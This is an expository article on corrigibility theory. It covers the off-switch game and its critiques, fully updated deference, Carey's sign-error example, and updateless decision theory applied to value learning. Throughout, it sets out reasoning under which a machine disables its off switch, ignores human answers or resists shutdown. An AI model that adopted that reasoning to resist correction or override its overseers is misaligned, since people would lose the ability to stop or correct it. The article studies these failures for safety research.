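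People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If β is 10, the owner stops a good dig 27 per cent of the time and allows a bad one 12 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies the same game without assuming this model of human error.

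An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that a machine not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since the right behaviour may vary. This handles the toddler case well but helps less when the machine wrongly takes a competent adult to be unreliable.

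### Listening without obeying

Neth's main example is an assistant called Rob that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. Alice wants the hotel with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 45 on average, so if her answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Her answer could be misleading because the microphone is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is mistaken about what she wants.

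Every assumption of Good's theorem holds here, and Rob still doesn't defer. The theorem applies to an agent that learns something and then chooses freely, but a machine that defers gives up the choice. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no. The probability that she wants the hotel falls from 90 to about 16 per cent, but the expected value of booking is still about 2.8, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If Rob were free to choose after hearing her, it would book whether she said yes or no. Listening is therefore worth 40 to Rob, the same as not asking, while obeying is worth 39.7.

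One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably wrong. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that such cases will be rare. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals about what they want, and that a single mistake could be irreversible. For example, a machine might be so confident in its plan to stop climate change that it never asks whether people mind that the plan would turn the sky permanently orange.

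Neth's other two objections are reasons why a machine may not value learning. First, it may not maximise expected utility, because its designers may want it to give extra weight to bad outcomes or to work with imprecise probabilities. Both kinds of agent sometimes turn down free information. Second, it may be unsure that it will update correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Any chance of such a failure, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

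These two objections are weaker in the original game. If the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U is, so a cautious machine has no reason to avoid it. Caution matters once the human can err. A cautious machine might value an option by starting from the worst possible outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. In the rose-bed example, this machine stops waiting at an error rate of about 16 per cent instead of 43. But it then switches itself off, so the owner loses some help but no control. Doubts about updating matter only if the machine has to interpret the human's answer and carry it out. If pressing the switch cuts the power, the machine doesn't need to update on anything.

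### What the owner can't see

A human who reasons perfectly may still lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is enough to make a machine act without permission. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether that code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

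| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person doesn't learn whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. This earns 1 on average. But when the code is legacy, the person's rule is wrong on both versions. The assistant therefore does best by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern, which earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. If it could tell the person whether the code was legacy or modern, it could always wait and they would earn 2 on average.

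Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the assistant may wait less when the person learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, and they earn 1. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and they earn 4/3. Better communication can also reduce waiting. In some games, letting the assistant send one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

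These assistants all maximise the person's expected payoff, so their failure to wait is harmful only if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that it often will. They leave open how common such cases are outside constructed examples.

### More than one round

In the original game, a machine that switches off gives up only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave's forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The machine concludes that this action is worse than doing nothing, but the second action might still be good and there are 99 rounds left. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the second action. The problem disappears if the human can also say "wait", which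 tells the machine to drop the proposal but stay on. An instruction to switch off then implies that none of its other actions would help either.

Asking may also inconvenience the owner. In the rose example, waiting for a faultless owner is worth 2 more than digging at once if the machine is 90 per cent sure that digging is good, but only 0.2 more if it is 99 per cent sure. If each interruption reduces the value to the owner by 0.5, the first machine asks and the second doesn't. Freedman and Gleave note that a robot which asked before rinsing every plate would be nearly useless, so it is sometimes better for a machine not to ask. They also find that the machines in their examples mostly pause or act cautiously after the human tells them to stop, and rarely go ahead with the rejected plan.

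### A machine that has learned everything it can

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generalised this into an objection he calls the *problem of fully updated deference*.

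*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the objection with a machine that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts to make blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two equally likely. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing has an expected value of 0.5, and so does making half of each. Letting the programmers switch it off is better if what they do next would be worth more than 0.5. But the machine could instead resist, find out which product people want, and make only that, which is worth nearly 1. It would then have nothing left to learn from people and no reason to let them stop it, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now.

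The essay reports several replies from Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game. First, the machine in the story is certain that people want either paperclips or staples, which is possible only if its designers gave every other goal a prior probability of zero. Second, if its final view of human goals were only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Third, the off-switch argument also applies to the action "stay on and keep observing". The machine should propose this action and let people veto it, unless it already knows what they will say or the action is guaranteed to be harmless.

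Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead the machine to a goal far from what they really value. If somebody found a rule that led to the right goal, the machine would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct the rule.

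Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence will correct. If the true goal has a positive prior probability and the machine understands how people's behaviour depends on their goals, a well-informed machine that refuses to stop usually has a good reason. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got the prior or the model of behaviour wrong. Yudkowsky shows that uncertainty within the prior doesn't protect people from mistakes in the prior itself. None of Russell's replies removes that problem, though they make such a mistake look less likely or less harmful.

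### Mistakes in the program

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a mistake of this kind. A machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows it. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine believes the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky route whatever the human says, because that route looks better for either value of θ. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and people then lose 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9, so the machine is not worth using, whatever the human does.

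A shutdown command partway along the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The machine has the right probabilities for θ but is wrong about how θ affects the reward. The off-switch theorems don't apply, since they assume the machine's beliefs about what people value are correct. Carey notes that an error in the prior would cause the same problem.

If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, its expected value rises to 0.9. The human asks for the safe route and stops any machine that takes the risky one, so a working machine yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0. But a faulty machine will take a detour around the place where the command works, if there is one. A large reward for shutting down removes that incentive, but then working machines shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference gives the machine a reward for shutting down equal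 to what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if the detour slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if the detour increases it even slightly.

No design can survive every programming error, and Carey agrees that some part of the machine has to work. But that part should be small enough for programmers to verify. Carey proposes a separate shutdown module that can override the machine's actions. Even if the machine's prior and reward function are wrong, it should have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey considers such a system feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't construct one.

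*Human Control* (2023), a later paper by Carey and Everitt, gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it is certain that an attentive human would ask it to. The conditions are that the agent can work out the model's hidden variable from what it observes, that it can control whether it shuts down, that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly, and that the agent knows what the human has observed. None of these requires the agent to be uncertain.

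### How much comes from uncertainty?

For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

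The first term multiplies the machine's uncertainty by its estimate of how closely people's decisions follow their interests. If either is zero, the machine has no positive incentive to wait, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of its deference to each. The more uncertain the machine is, the more it could gain from a good answer, but how much of that gain it expects to get depends on its estimate of people's decisions.

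The machine's estimate of human reliability matters more as it learns about the goal. When it is 60 per cent sure about the roses, it waits even for an owner who errs two times in five, so a rough model of the owner is enough. When it is 99 per cent sure, it needs a more precise estimate, because it waits if it thinks the owner's error rate is 1 per cent but acts if it thinks the rate is 3 per cent. A machine that thinks people err one time in twenty stops waiting once it is about 97.4 per cent sure that an action is good. More evidence about the goal will often take it past that point, and from then on its deference depends almost entirely on how reliable it thinks people are.

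Designers could keep the machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to wait but made the machine less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers could instead program the machine to believe that people never err. It would then always wait, but it would also trust every mistaken approval. If the owner of the rose bed decided at random, the machine would expect waiting to be worth 6 when it was actually worth −1. Neth doubts that designers could build in such a belief, since a capable machine needs an accurate picture of human psychology for much of its other work. A commenter under Freedman and Gleave's post argues that human irrationality does little harm if the machine knows exactly how people go wrong, and that the serious failures come from a wrong model of people or a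 wrong prior over their values.

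## When does an updateless agent ignore what it learns about its goal?

An updateless machine may ignore what it learns about people's goals, even if its evidence is perfect and it cannot influence which goal is correct. The off-switch game assumes that a machine will act on what it learns.

In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski illustrates this with a superintelligent machine whose builders have concluded that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. In rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to produce, and rainbows are worth 0. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have seen enough of people to know which world it is in. It has four policies to choose from.

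| Policy | Expected utility, ordinary value hypotheses | Expected utility, nosy value hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, each value hypothesis scores only the world where it is correct. Making whatever people value is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, the highest score. UDT adopts that policy without updating and behaves exactly as an updateful agent would. The garden machine was the same kind of case.

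In the last column, both hypotheses are *nosy*. If people value rainbows, a rainbow in puppy-world is worth as much to them as a rainbow in their own world. Always making rainbows is therefore worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, which averages to 100. UDT prefers this to 95. In puppy-world, the machine learns within three seconds of starting up that people value puppies, and it still fills the universe with rainbows.

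In puppy-world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the policy's expected utility, while making rainbows adds 0.5 × 100 = 50. All of that 50 comes from the possibility that people value rainbows, which the machine has by then ruled out. An updateful agent would drop that possibility, but a UDT agent still gives it its prior probability. As in counterfactual mugging, choosing in advance and choosing step by step lead to different actions because the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does in the other.

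### How much concern for other worlds is too much?

In Demski's two versions, a hypothesis gives other worlds either no weight or as much weight as its own. The same arithmetic covers the cases in between. Let k be the weight that each hypothesis gives to the other world, so k is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. The four policies then have the following values:

- Make what people value: 95
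- Always make rainbows: 50(1 + k)
- Always make puppies: 45(1 + k)
- Make what people don't value: 95k

Always making rainbows is better than following the evidence when k exceeds 0.9. If k exceeds about 1.11, so that people care more about the other world than about their own, the best policy is to make the wrong thing in both. k can also be an average over the builders' uncertainty. If they are 95 per cent sure that people who value rainbows are completely nosy, and otherwise think them not nosy at all, k is 0.95 and the machine ignores its evidence.

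For other priors and payoffs, let p be the prior probability of rainbow-world, r the value of rainbows to people who value them, and q the value of puppies to people who value those. Write A = p × r and B = (1 − p) × q. Following the evidence is worth A + B. Always making rainbows is worth A(1 + k), and always making puppies is worth B(1 + k). The machine therefore ignores its evidence, for k up to 1, when

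k > (smaller of A and B) / (larger of A and B)

and it then makes whichever product has the larger total everywhere.

| Prior probability of rainbow-world | Value of rainbows | Value of puppies | k above which evidence stops mattering | What the machine then always makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | Rainbows |
| 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 0.28 | Puppies |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 90 | 0.09 | Rainbows |
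| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.009 | Rainbows |

The threshold of 0.9 in Demski's example is high only because the two hypotheses are so evenly matched. In the last row, a hypothesis that the builders thought 99 per cent likely to be false needs less than one per cent nosiness to control what the machine does. The threshold also depends on an exchange rate that somebody had to choose, since the goals themselves don't determine how many units of utility a rainbow is worth.

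Only the nosiness of the intruding hypothesis matters. In puppy-world, the agent compares 45 for puppies with 50k for rainbows, where k is the weight that people who value rainbows give to puppy-world. Caring only about their own world doesn't protect people who value puppies.

More hypotheses make things worse. Suppose the machine has learned that hypothesis j is correct, and every hypothesis gives weight k to each world where another one is correct. The best action a in that world maximises

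P(j) × u_j(a) + k × (sum over i ≠ j of P(i) × u_i(a))

Suppose there are a hundred equally probable hypotheses. The correct one gives 100 to one action, and the other 99 each give 10 to a second action. The others outweigh the correct hypothesis once k × 99 × 10 exceeds 100, which is when k is just above 0.1. If k is 1, the formula becomes the sum of P(i) × u_i(a) over all the hypotheses. That sum is the same in every world, so the machine acts as if it had learned nothing about its goal.

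Better evidence doesn't help much either. Suppose the garden machine's owner is nosy: an owner who wants vegetables also counts, with weight k, the vegetables the machine would plant for an owner who wants flowers, and an owner who wants flowers does the same with flowers. If the letter is right nine times in ten, following it is worth 8.1 + 0.9k and always planting vegetables is worth 5(1 + k), so the machine ignores the letter once k exceeds about 0.76. An infallible letter would raise that threshold only to 0.8. Collecting more evidence therefore can't make up for a bad exchange rate between goals, as it can for an updateful agent.

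### How can a goal depend on a world that isn't real?

A utility function may seem unable to be nosy. A standard description of a world is a list that marks every proposition true or false, and a utility function maps that list to a score. For example, it might count the locations L for which "there is a puppy at location L" is true. A fact-checking utility function, which looks up what people value before it scores the world, counts rainbows only in rainbow-world, so it seems to have no way to count the ones in puppy-world.

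Demski answers that one world can contain facts about another. Rainbow-world may contain a true proposition about what the machine would have done in puppy-world, and a utility function can depend on that proposition like any other. A good enough proxy will do, such as a detailed simulation of puppy-world that somebody runs in rainbow-world. Other possible worlds don't have to exist, and there doesn't even have to be a precise fact about what would have happened in them.

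Mathematics may also supply a proxy. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe both worlds, at least approximately. The machine can't change a mathematical fact in the ordinary sense, but an accurate description of puppy-world includes the machine's own program, and the machine's choice of policy settles what that program does there. Demski's example of a person with nosy values is somebody who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for patterns on a grid, even when no computer displays it. If that person loves puppies and counts puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, their score depends on much more than the puppies around them.

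A hypothesis can also have this effect without giving any value to other worlds. Suppose a predictor in puppy-world simulates what the machine does in rainbow-world, and creates or destroys real puppies accordingly. People in puppy-world may care only about their own puppies, but how many they get depends on what the machine does in rainbow-world. The machine's beliefs about the predictor now link the two worlds.

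Demski credits Diffractor, a LessWrong user, with discovering the phenomenon and naming it "nosy neighbors". By 2018, forum users were already debating whether such values are rational. One sceptic compared them to thanking Zeus for the news that cows have feelings, and then concluding that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had announced the opposite. That conclusion stops sounding odd if the messenger is a computer that might have malfunctioned, since a faulty message wouldn't change how cows feel. The ordinary treatment, with two possible worlds and an imperfect signal about which is real, gives the same verdict without nosy values, so some apparent nosiness is just a response to fallible evidence.

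cousin it, a LessWrong user whose discussion with Demski inspired much of *Geometric UDT*, raised a similar doubt with a pair of envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the computation and collects the $100. An agent without enough time leaves both envelopes closed, because opening one at random is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. The agent learns perfectly well. To spoil this, a nosy hypothesis would have to put the money in the left envelope even in the world where it is in the right one. cousin it found it just as hard to make sense of an agent that values paperclips even in the world where it values staples.

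The comparison is less damaging for values than for envelopes. The money can't be in both envelopes, but an agent that values paperclips can consistently want more of them even in a situation where it would have valued staples. People often have values like this. Somebody who thinks torture is wrong doesn't usually think it would be fine in a world where everyone approved of it. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objected to the essay calling ordinary hypotheses "nice neighbors", arguing that such neighbors don't mind if everybody around them is being tortured.

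Demski does not give nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero because, if human values are nosy, a machine with that prior could never learn them. Ruling them out would be hard anyway, since a designer would have to check that no candidate utility function refers, even indirectly, to a simulation or a piece of mathematics that describes another world.

Another suggestion in the 2018 discussion was that nosiness might limit itself, since people who spread their concern over many worlds have less of it for each. Suppose every hypothesis has the same total amount of concern, and a nosy one divides it in the ratio 1 to k between its own world and the other. If only the people who value rainbows are nosy, and k is 1, rainbows in puppy-world add 25 instead of 50. Puppies add 45, so the machine follows the evidence. But if the people who value puppies are equally nosy, the 45 shrinks to 22.5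 and the machine goes back to making rainbows. A fixed total therefore protects ordinary hypotheses against a nosy one, but doesn't help when both are nosy. The designer would also have to justify fixing the total, because it is another choice of exchange rate.

### Is the machine making a mistake?

One commenter under Demski's essay argued that the machine is right. If people who value rainbows want rainbows in every world, and people who value puppies want puppies in every world, there is no point in finding out which world is real. The commenter concluded that the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

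Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50-50 split means. If it is the best available description of people's preferences, which really are half for puppies and half for rainbows, then the machine should make rainbows. But if people have definite values and are only unsure what they are, the best outcome for people is the one that satisfies their true values. A universe full of rainbows would then be an avoidable catastrophe if people value puppies. The commenter answered that the second reading doesn't help if both hypotheses are nosy. Demski granted that, on an expected-utility argument, people gain from tying the machine's values to their own only if those values are not nosy.

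Demski also gave an argument that doesn't rely on expected utility. It resembles the reasoning of statisticians who assume that a quantity has a true but unknown value, and look for methods with guarantees that hold whatever that value is. The argument is that people should prefer an option they can prove is better by their true values, even when they don't know what those values are. The scores of the four policies under each hypothesis, with k equal to 1, show how much this argument can establish.

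| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 |
| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 |

No policy in the table, and no random mixture of policies, beats "always make rainbows" in both columns, because every alternative scores less than 200 in the first column. So people couldn't prove that any other option in the example is better whatever their values are. Avoiding the catastrophe in puppy-world lowers their score by 100 if they turn out to value rainbows.

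The table also supports the commenter in another way. Suppose the machine tossed a coin at the start to choose between making rainbows everywhere and making puppies everywhere. People who value rainbows would expect 0.5 × 200 = 100 and people who value puppies would expect 90, the same scores as for following the evidence. For completely nosy people, then, finding out what they value is no better than tossing a coin.

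But this holds only if k is exactly 1. If k is 0.95, the coin toss is worth 97.5 to people who value rainbows and 87.75 to people who value puppies, while following the evidence is still worth 100 and 90. Both groups would rather have the machine learn than toss a coin. UDT still makes rainbows everywhere, because 50 × 1.95 = 97.5 is more than 95. Demski's complaint is stronger in this range than in the original example, because the evidence is useful by both groups' standards and the machine doesn't use it.

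Following the evidence guarantees people a tolerable result of at least 90, whatever they value, while making rainbows everywhere may give them nothing. That guarantee matters to somebody who doesn't trust the 50-50 prior enough to gamble on it. Demski mentions that one could defend the preference for learning in this way, by treating uncertainty about values as too deep for definite probabilities, but says that the essay wasn't meant to make this argument.

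The first commenter suggested a different explanation: the machine seems wrong because people want to follow a good process for working out what they value, and don't treat their values as a fixed but unknown right answer with probabilities attached. A correctly built machine would follow that process too, rather than reason from a prior over the process's possible results. The commenter saw nothing wrong with updateless reasoning if people didn't want to follow such a process.

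The commenter is right if the assumptions are meant literally, because a machine that trusts a 50-50 prior over two completely nosy hypotheses maximises expected utility by making rainbows. Demski's worry applies better to designers, who have little reason to believe they could write down the right prior over human values, with the right amount of nosiness in each. If they overestimate how nosy human values are, the machine will sacrifice what people turn out to value for values that nobody has.

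### Caring only about one's own world

Another commenter thought the fault lay in the goal the builders had given the machine, which was to maximise *globally* whatever pattern of values it would go on to find in people. The commenter said an easy fix would be to tell it to maximise that pattern *locally*, so that it tries to match the values it observes in its own world rather than find an output that is right across all worlds.

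The fix sets k to 0 in the formula. Following the evidence is then worth 95 and always making rainbows is worth 50, so the machine learns. The machine is still updateless. It would still pay in counterfactual mugging, because the prize there is ordinary money in a branch to which UDT gives weight. The fix therefore preserves the behaviour that people want from UDT in such cases.

Under the fix, if human values are nosy, the machine will learn what people want and then disregard part of it. That may be acceptable, since people in puppy-world at least get puppies. The fix also doesn't stop the predictor from influencing the machine. Even if people care only about their own world, a predictor in rainbow-world might double the rainbows there if the machine would have made rainbows in puppy-world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 again, against 95 for following the evidence.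 Whether the machine should accept such an offer is the original question about counterfactual mugging, with rainbows in place of money.

For the fix to work, the builders would also have to tie the machine's goal to what people in that world value, and treat its observations only as evidence of those values. If its goal were to make its output match the pattern it observes, it would have a reason to influence what it observes, just as the garden machine had a reason to forge the letter when its goal was whatever was written in the letter.

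### A case where updateless value learning works

In the 2018 discussion, one participant announced a result in which value learning in UDT works well and avoids the problem of nosy values. The result was very probably the one in *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a LessWrong post from a few weeks earlier about an agent that may be copied many times and must decide how much each copy counts.

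Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that you will become 100 copies tomorrow, and otherwise nothing happens. You can bet on the copying or against it, and every copy gets a dollar if the bet is right. Two principles lead to opposite bets. The *self-sampling assumption* weights each outcome by its ordinary probability, however many copies it contains, so the odds are 10 to 1 against copying. The *self-indication assumption* also multiplies by the number of copies, so the odds are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, in favour. Everybody who exists after one round remembers it and plays the next.

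The agent in the post is updateless and never changes its values. It gives half of its concern to copies as weighted by self-indication and half to copies as weighted by self-sampling. Before the first round, the two bets are worth the same to it. After one round, the future copies of a player who remembers being copied have ten times as much weight under self-indication as under self-sampling. In the second round, betting on copying is therefore worth (10/11 × 10/11) + (1/11 × 1/11) = 101/121, and betting against it is worth 20/121. For a player who remembers not being copied, these values are swapped, so that player bets against copying. With more rounds, each player bets on whatever has happened to them more often, as if they had learned which principle is true.

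The agent can do this because each player's bet benefits only that player's own future copies. The branches don't affect one another, so a fixed set of values produces different behaviour after different memories, as it does for the machine with ordinary value hypotheses. The post therefore shows that UDT can learn something like a goal, but not how to handle a goal that also counts what happens in other branches.

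A commenter on the post pointed out that choosing how much to care about each copy can produce behaviour that looks like almost any kind of learning, including kinds that break the rules of probability. For example, an agent might value money for copies that have seen heads, tails, heads, and then stop valuing it for those same copies after the next toss, whichever way the coin lands. So behaviour that looks like learning is weak evidence that the agent has found out anything true. The post concedes that, from a neutral point of view, nobody can tell what the agent is learning.

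### Paperclips for lollipops

LessWrong users have also argued over a trade that resembles the puppies and rainbows case. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P, the reverse is true. You want only paperclips, and you find yourself in world L. Someone who wants only lollipops tells you that, before learning which world this was, they committed to giving all their resources to paperclip makers in world P, provided that paperclip makers would do the same for them in world L. They now ask you for all your resources.

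Suppose one person's resources make 10 units of the easy product or 1 unit of the hard one, and the two worlds are equally likely in advance. If you never trade, you expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 paperclips. If you are the kind of agent that honours the deal, you get none in world L and 20 in world P, so you expect 10. The same calculation applies to lollipops. An updateless agent honours the deal, while an updateful agent that knows it is in world L keeps its one paperclip.

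The example came up in a discussion of agents that don't know their own goals. One participant objected that any world where its goal happens to be easy to satisfy would determine what an updateless agent does, and the agent would keep sacrificing what it actually cares about for what it might have cared about. The reply was that UDT already recommends paying the lollipop maker, which is much the same. If the two traders are instead two possible goals of one machine, paying means making lollipops after learning that its actual goal is to make paperclips.

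Both cases ask the agent to give up a hard goal for an easy one, as the reply says, but only the trade benefits each side by its own values. Somebody who wants only paperclips expects 10 of them with the deal and 5.5 without it, so they have a reason to agree in advance however many lollipops a paperclip is worth. A policy of always making rainbows gives people who value puppies nothing in return. Their score falls from 90 to 0, and the policy scores higher overall only because UDT adds their loss to other people's gain. The person who replied also didn't think an agent should accept every such offer. If somebody who wanted to maximise pain pointed out that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, that would be no reason to give them anything.

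### When the predictor takes the evidence into account

The same dependence on other branches also appears when the agent knows its goal, as in counterfactual mugging with practice flips, where the agent doesn't know the coin's bias. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT treats the practice flips as evidence exactly when Omega does. Omega does so when it considers what the agent would have done after the same flips, rather than the agent's average behaviour over all the flips it might have seen.

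An Omega that does a little of both behaves much like a slightly nosy hypothesis. Suppose that with probability m Omega uses the agent's average behaviour, and otherwise it considers the same flips the agent saw. After ten heads in a row, the agent's estimate for heads is 11/12. Its policy of paying after those flips is then worth, each time they occur,

−10 × 11/12 + (1 − m) × 100 × 1/12 + m × 100 × 1/2

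The last term has 1/2 instead of 1/12 because the agent's average behaviour affects the prize in every branch where the coin lands tails, including the many where the practice flips came out differently. If m is 0, the total is about −0.83 and the agent should refuse. But the total is positive once m, the chance that Omega ignores the practice flips, exceeds 0.02, so the agent should then pay even after ten heads in a row. If m is above 0.2, the agent will pay no matter how many heads in a row it sees.

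In the puppies and rainbows case, nosy values play the role that Omega plays in the practice flips. The machine's score under these values depends on what it does in all the worlds it might have found itself in, so the best policy gives little weight to the world it is in. This looks more reasonable in the practice flips, because Omega really does pay based on what the agent does across those worlds, and the agent gains money on average.

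Demski and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that UDT behaves updatefully "unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". In an earlier essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski questions whether the reason is always good. An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that an agent which eventually follows its evidence is throwing away a good reason to do otherwise. Demski replies that the reason is good only if the prior is, and a prior broad enough to learn from also gives weight to many absurd worlds. A completely nosy machine is very sensitive to its prior. Whatever it learns about people in its first three seconds, it makes rainbows everywhere if its builders gave rainbow-world a prior probability above 9/19, or about 47.4 per cent, and puppies everywhere if they gave it less.

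## Can the possible goals bargain over one policy?

A UDT agent makes rainbows for people who value puppies because it adds up scores across value hypotheses, so a large gain under one hypothesis can outweigh a total loss under another. *Geometric UDT* replaces the sum with a bargain between the value hypotheses over the agent's whole policy, and the agent adopts the policy they would agree on. The bargain is hypothetical and explains the form of the calculation, which the agent does once, at the start.

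### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory deals with parties who could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the agreements. For two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂ and fallbacks d₁ and d₂, it picks the outcome with the largest value of

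(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party below its fallback.

Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, so when the total is the same it favours even gains. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare an agreement that gives each of two parties a gain of 4 with one that gives gains of 2 and 6. Both total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule picks the first. A party with a better fallback also gets more. If two parties can divide 12 units in any way and both fallbacks are 0, each gets 6. If one party's fallback is 4 instead, that party gets 8 and the other gets 4.

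Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: rescaling a party's utility function doesn't change the outcome, no other available outcome is better for one party without being worse for another, parties in identical positions get identical results, and removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference. The first condition is the attractive one for an agent with an unknown goal, because the possible goals don't come with a common scale for comparing their utilities. Demski says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that others would be worth considering.

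### Puppies, rainbows and a fallback

Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Its fallback b is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses

π = argmax over c of the product over i of ( E[ u | H_i, c ] − E[ u | H_i, b ] )

where c runs over complete policies. Each factor is the expected gain from c over the fallback if H_i is correct. Whatever people turn out to value, they can expect at least as much as they would have got from an updateful machine, provided that their values are on the list of hypotheses.

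With the original nosy payoffs, the fallback is to make whichever people value, rainbows or puppies. This scores 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. No policy or random mixture of policies raises one score without lowering the other, so bargaining doesn't change the fallback. The machine therefore follows the evidence about what people value, whereas ordinary UDT would make rainbows everywhere.

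If each product were instead twice as easy to make in the world where people don't value it, rainbows made in puppy-world would be worth 200 to people who value rainbows, and puppies made in rainbow-world would be worth 180 to people who value puppies.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
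| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | +200 and −90 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | −100 and +180 |
| Make what people don't value | 200 | 180 | +100 and +90 |

The last policy is a swap that doubles both scores. Its product of gains is 100 × 90 = 9,000, and no mixture with the other policies has a higher product. The machine therefore makes rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world.

This is a good deal only if people are as nosy as the hypotheses assume. In puppy-world, the machine knows that people value puppies and gives them none. Their 180 comes entirely from puppies that the machine would have made in a different world. If the designers overestimated how much people care about other worlds, people could end up with almost nothing, as they could under ordinary UDT.

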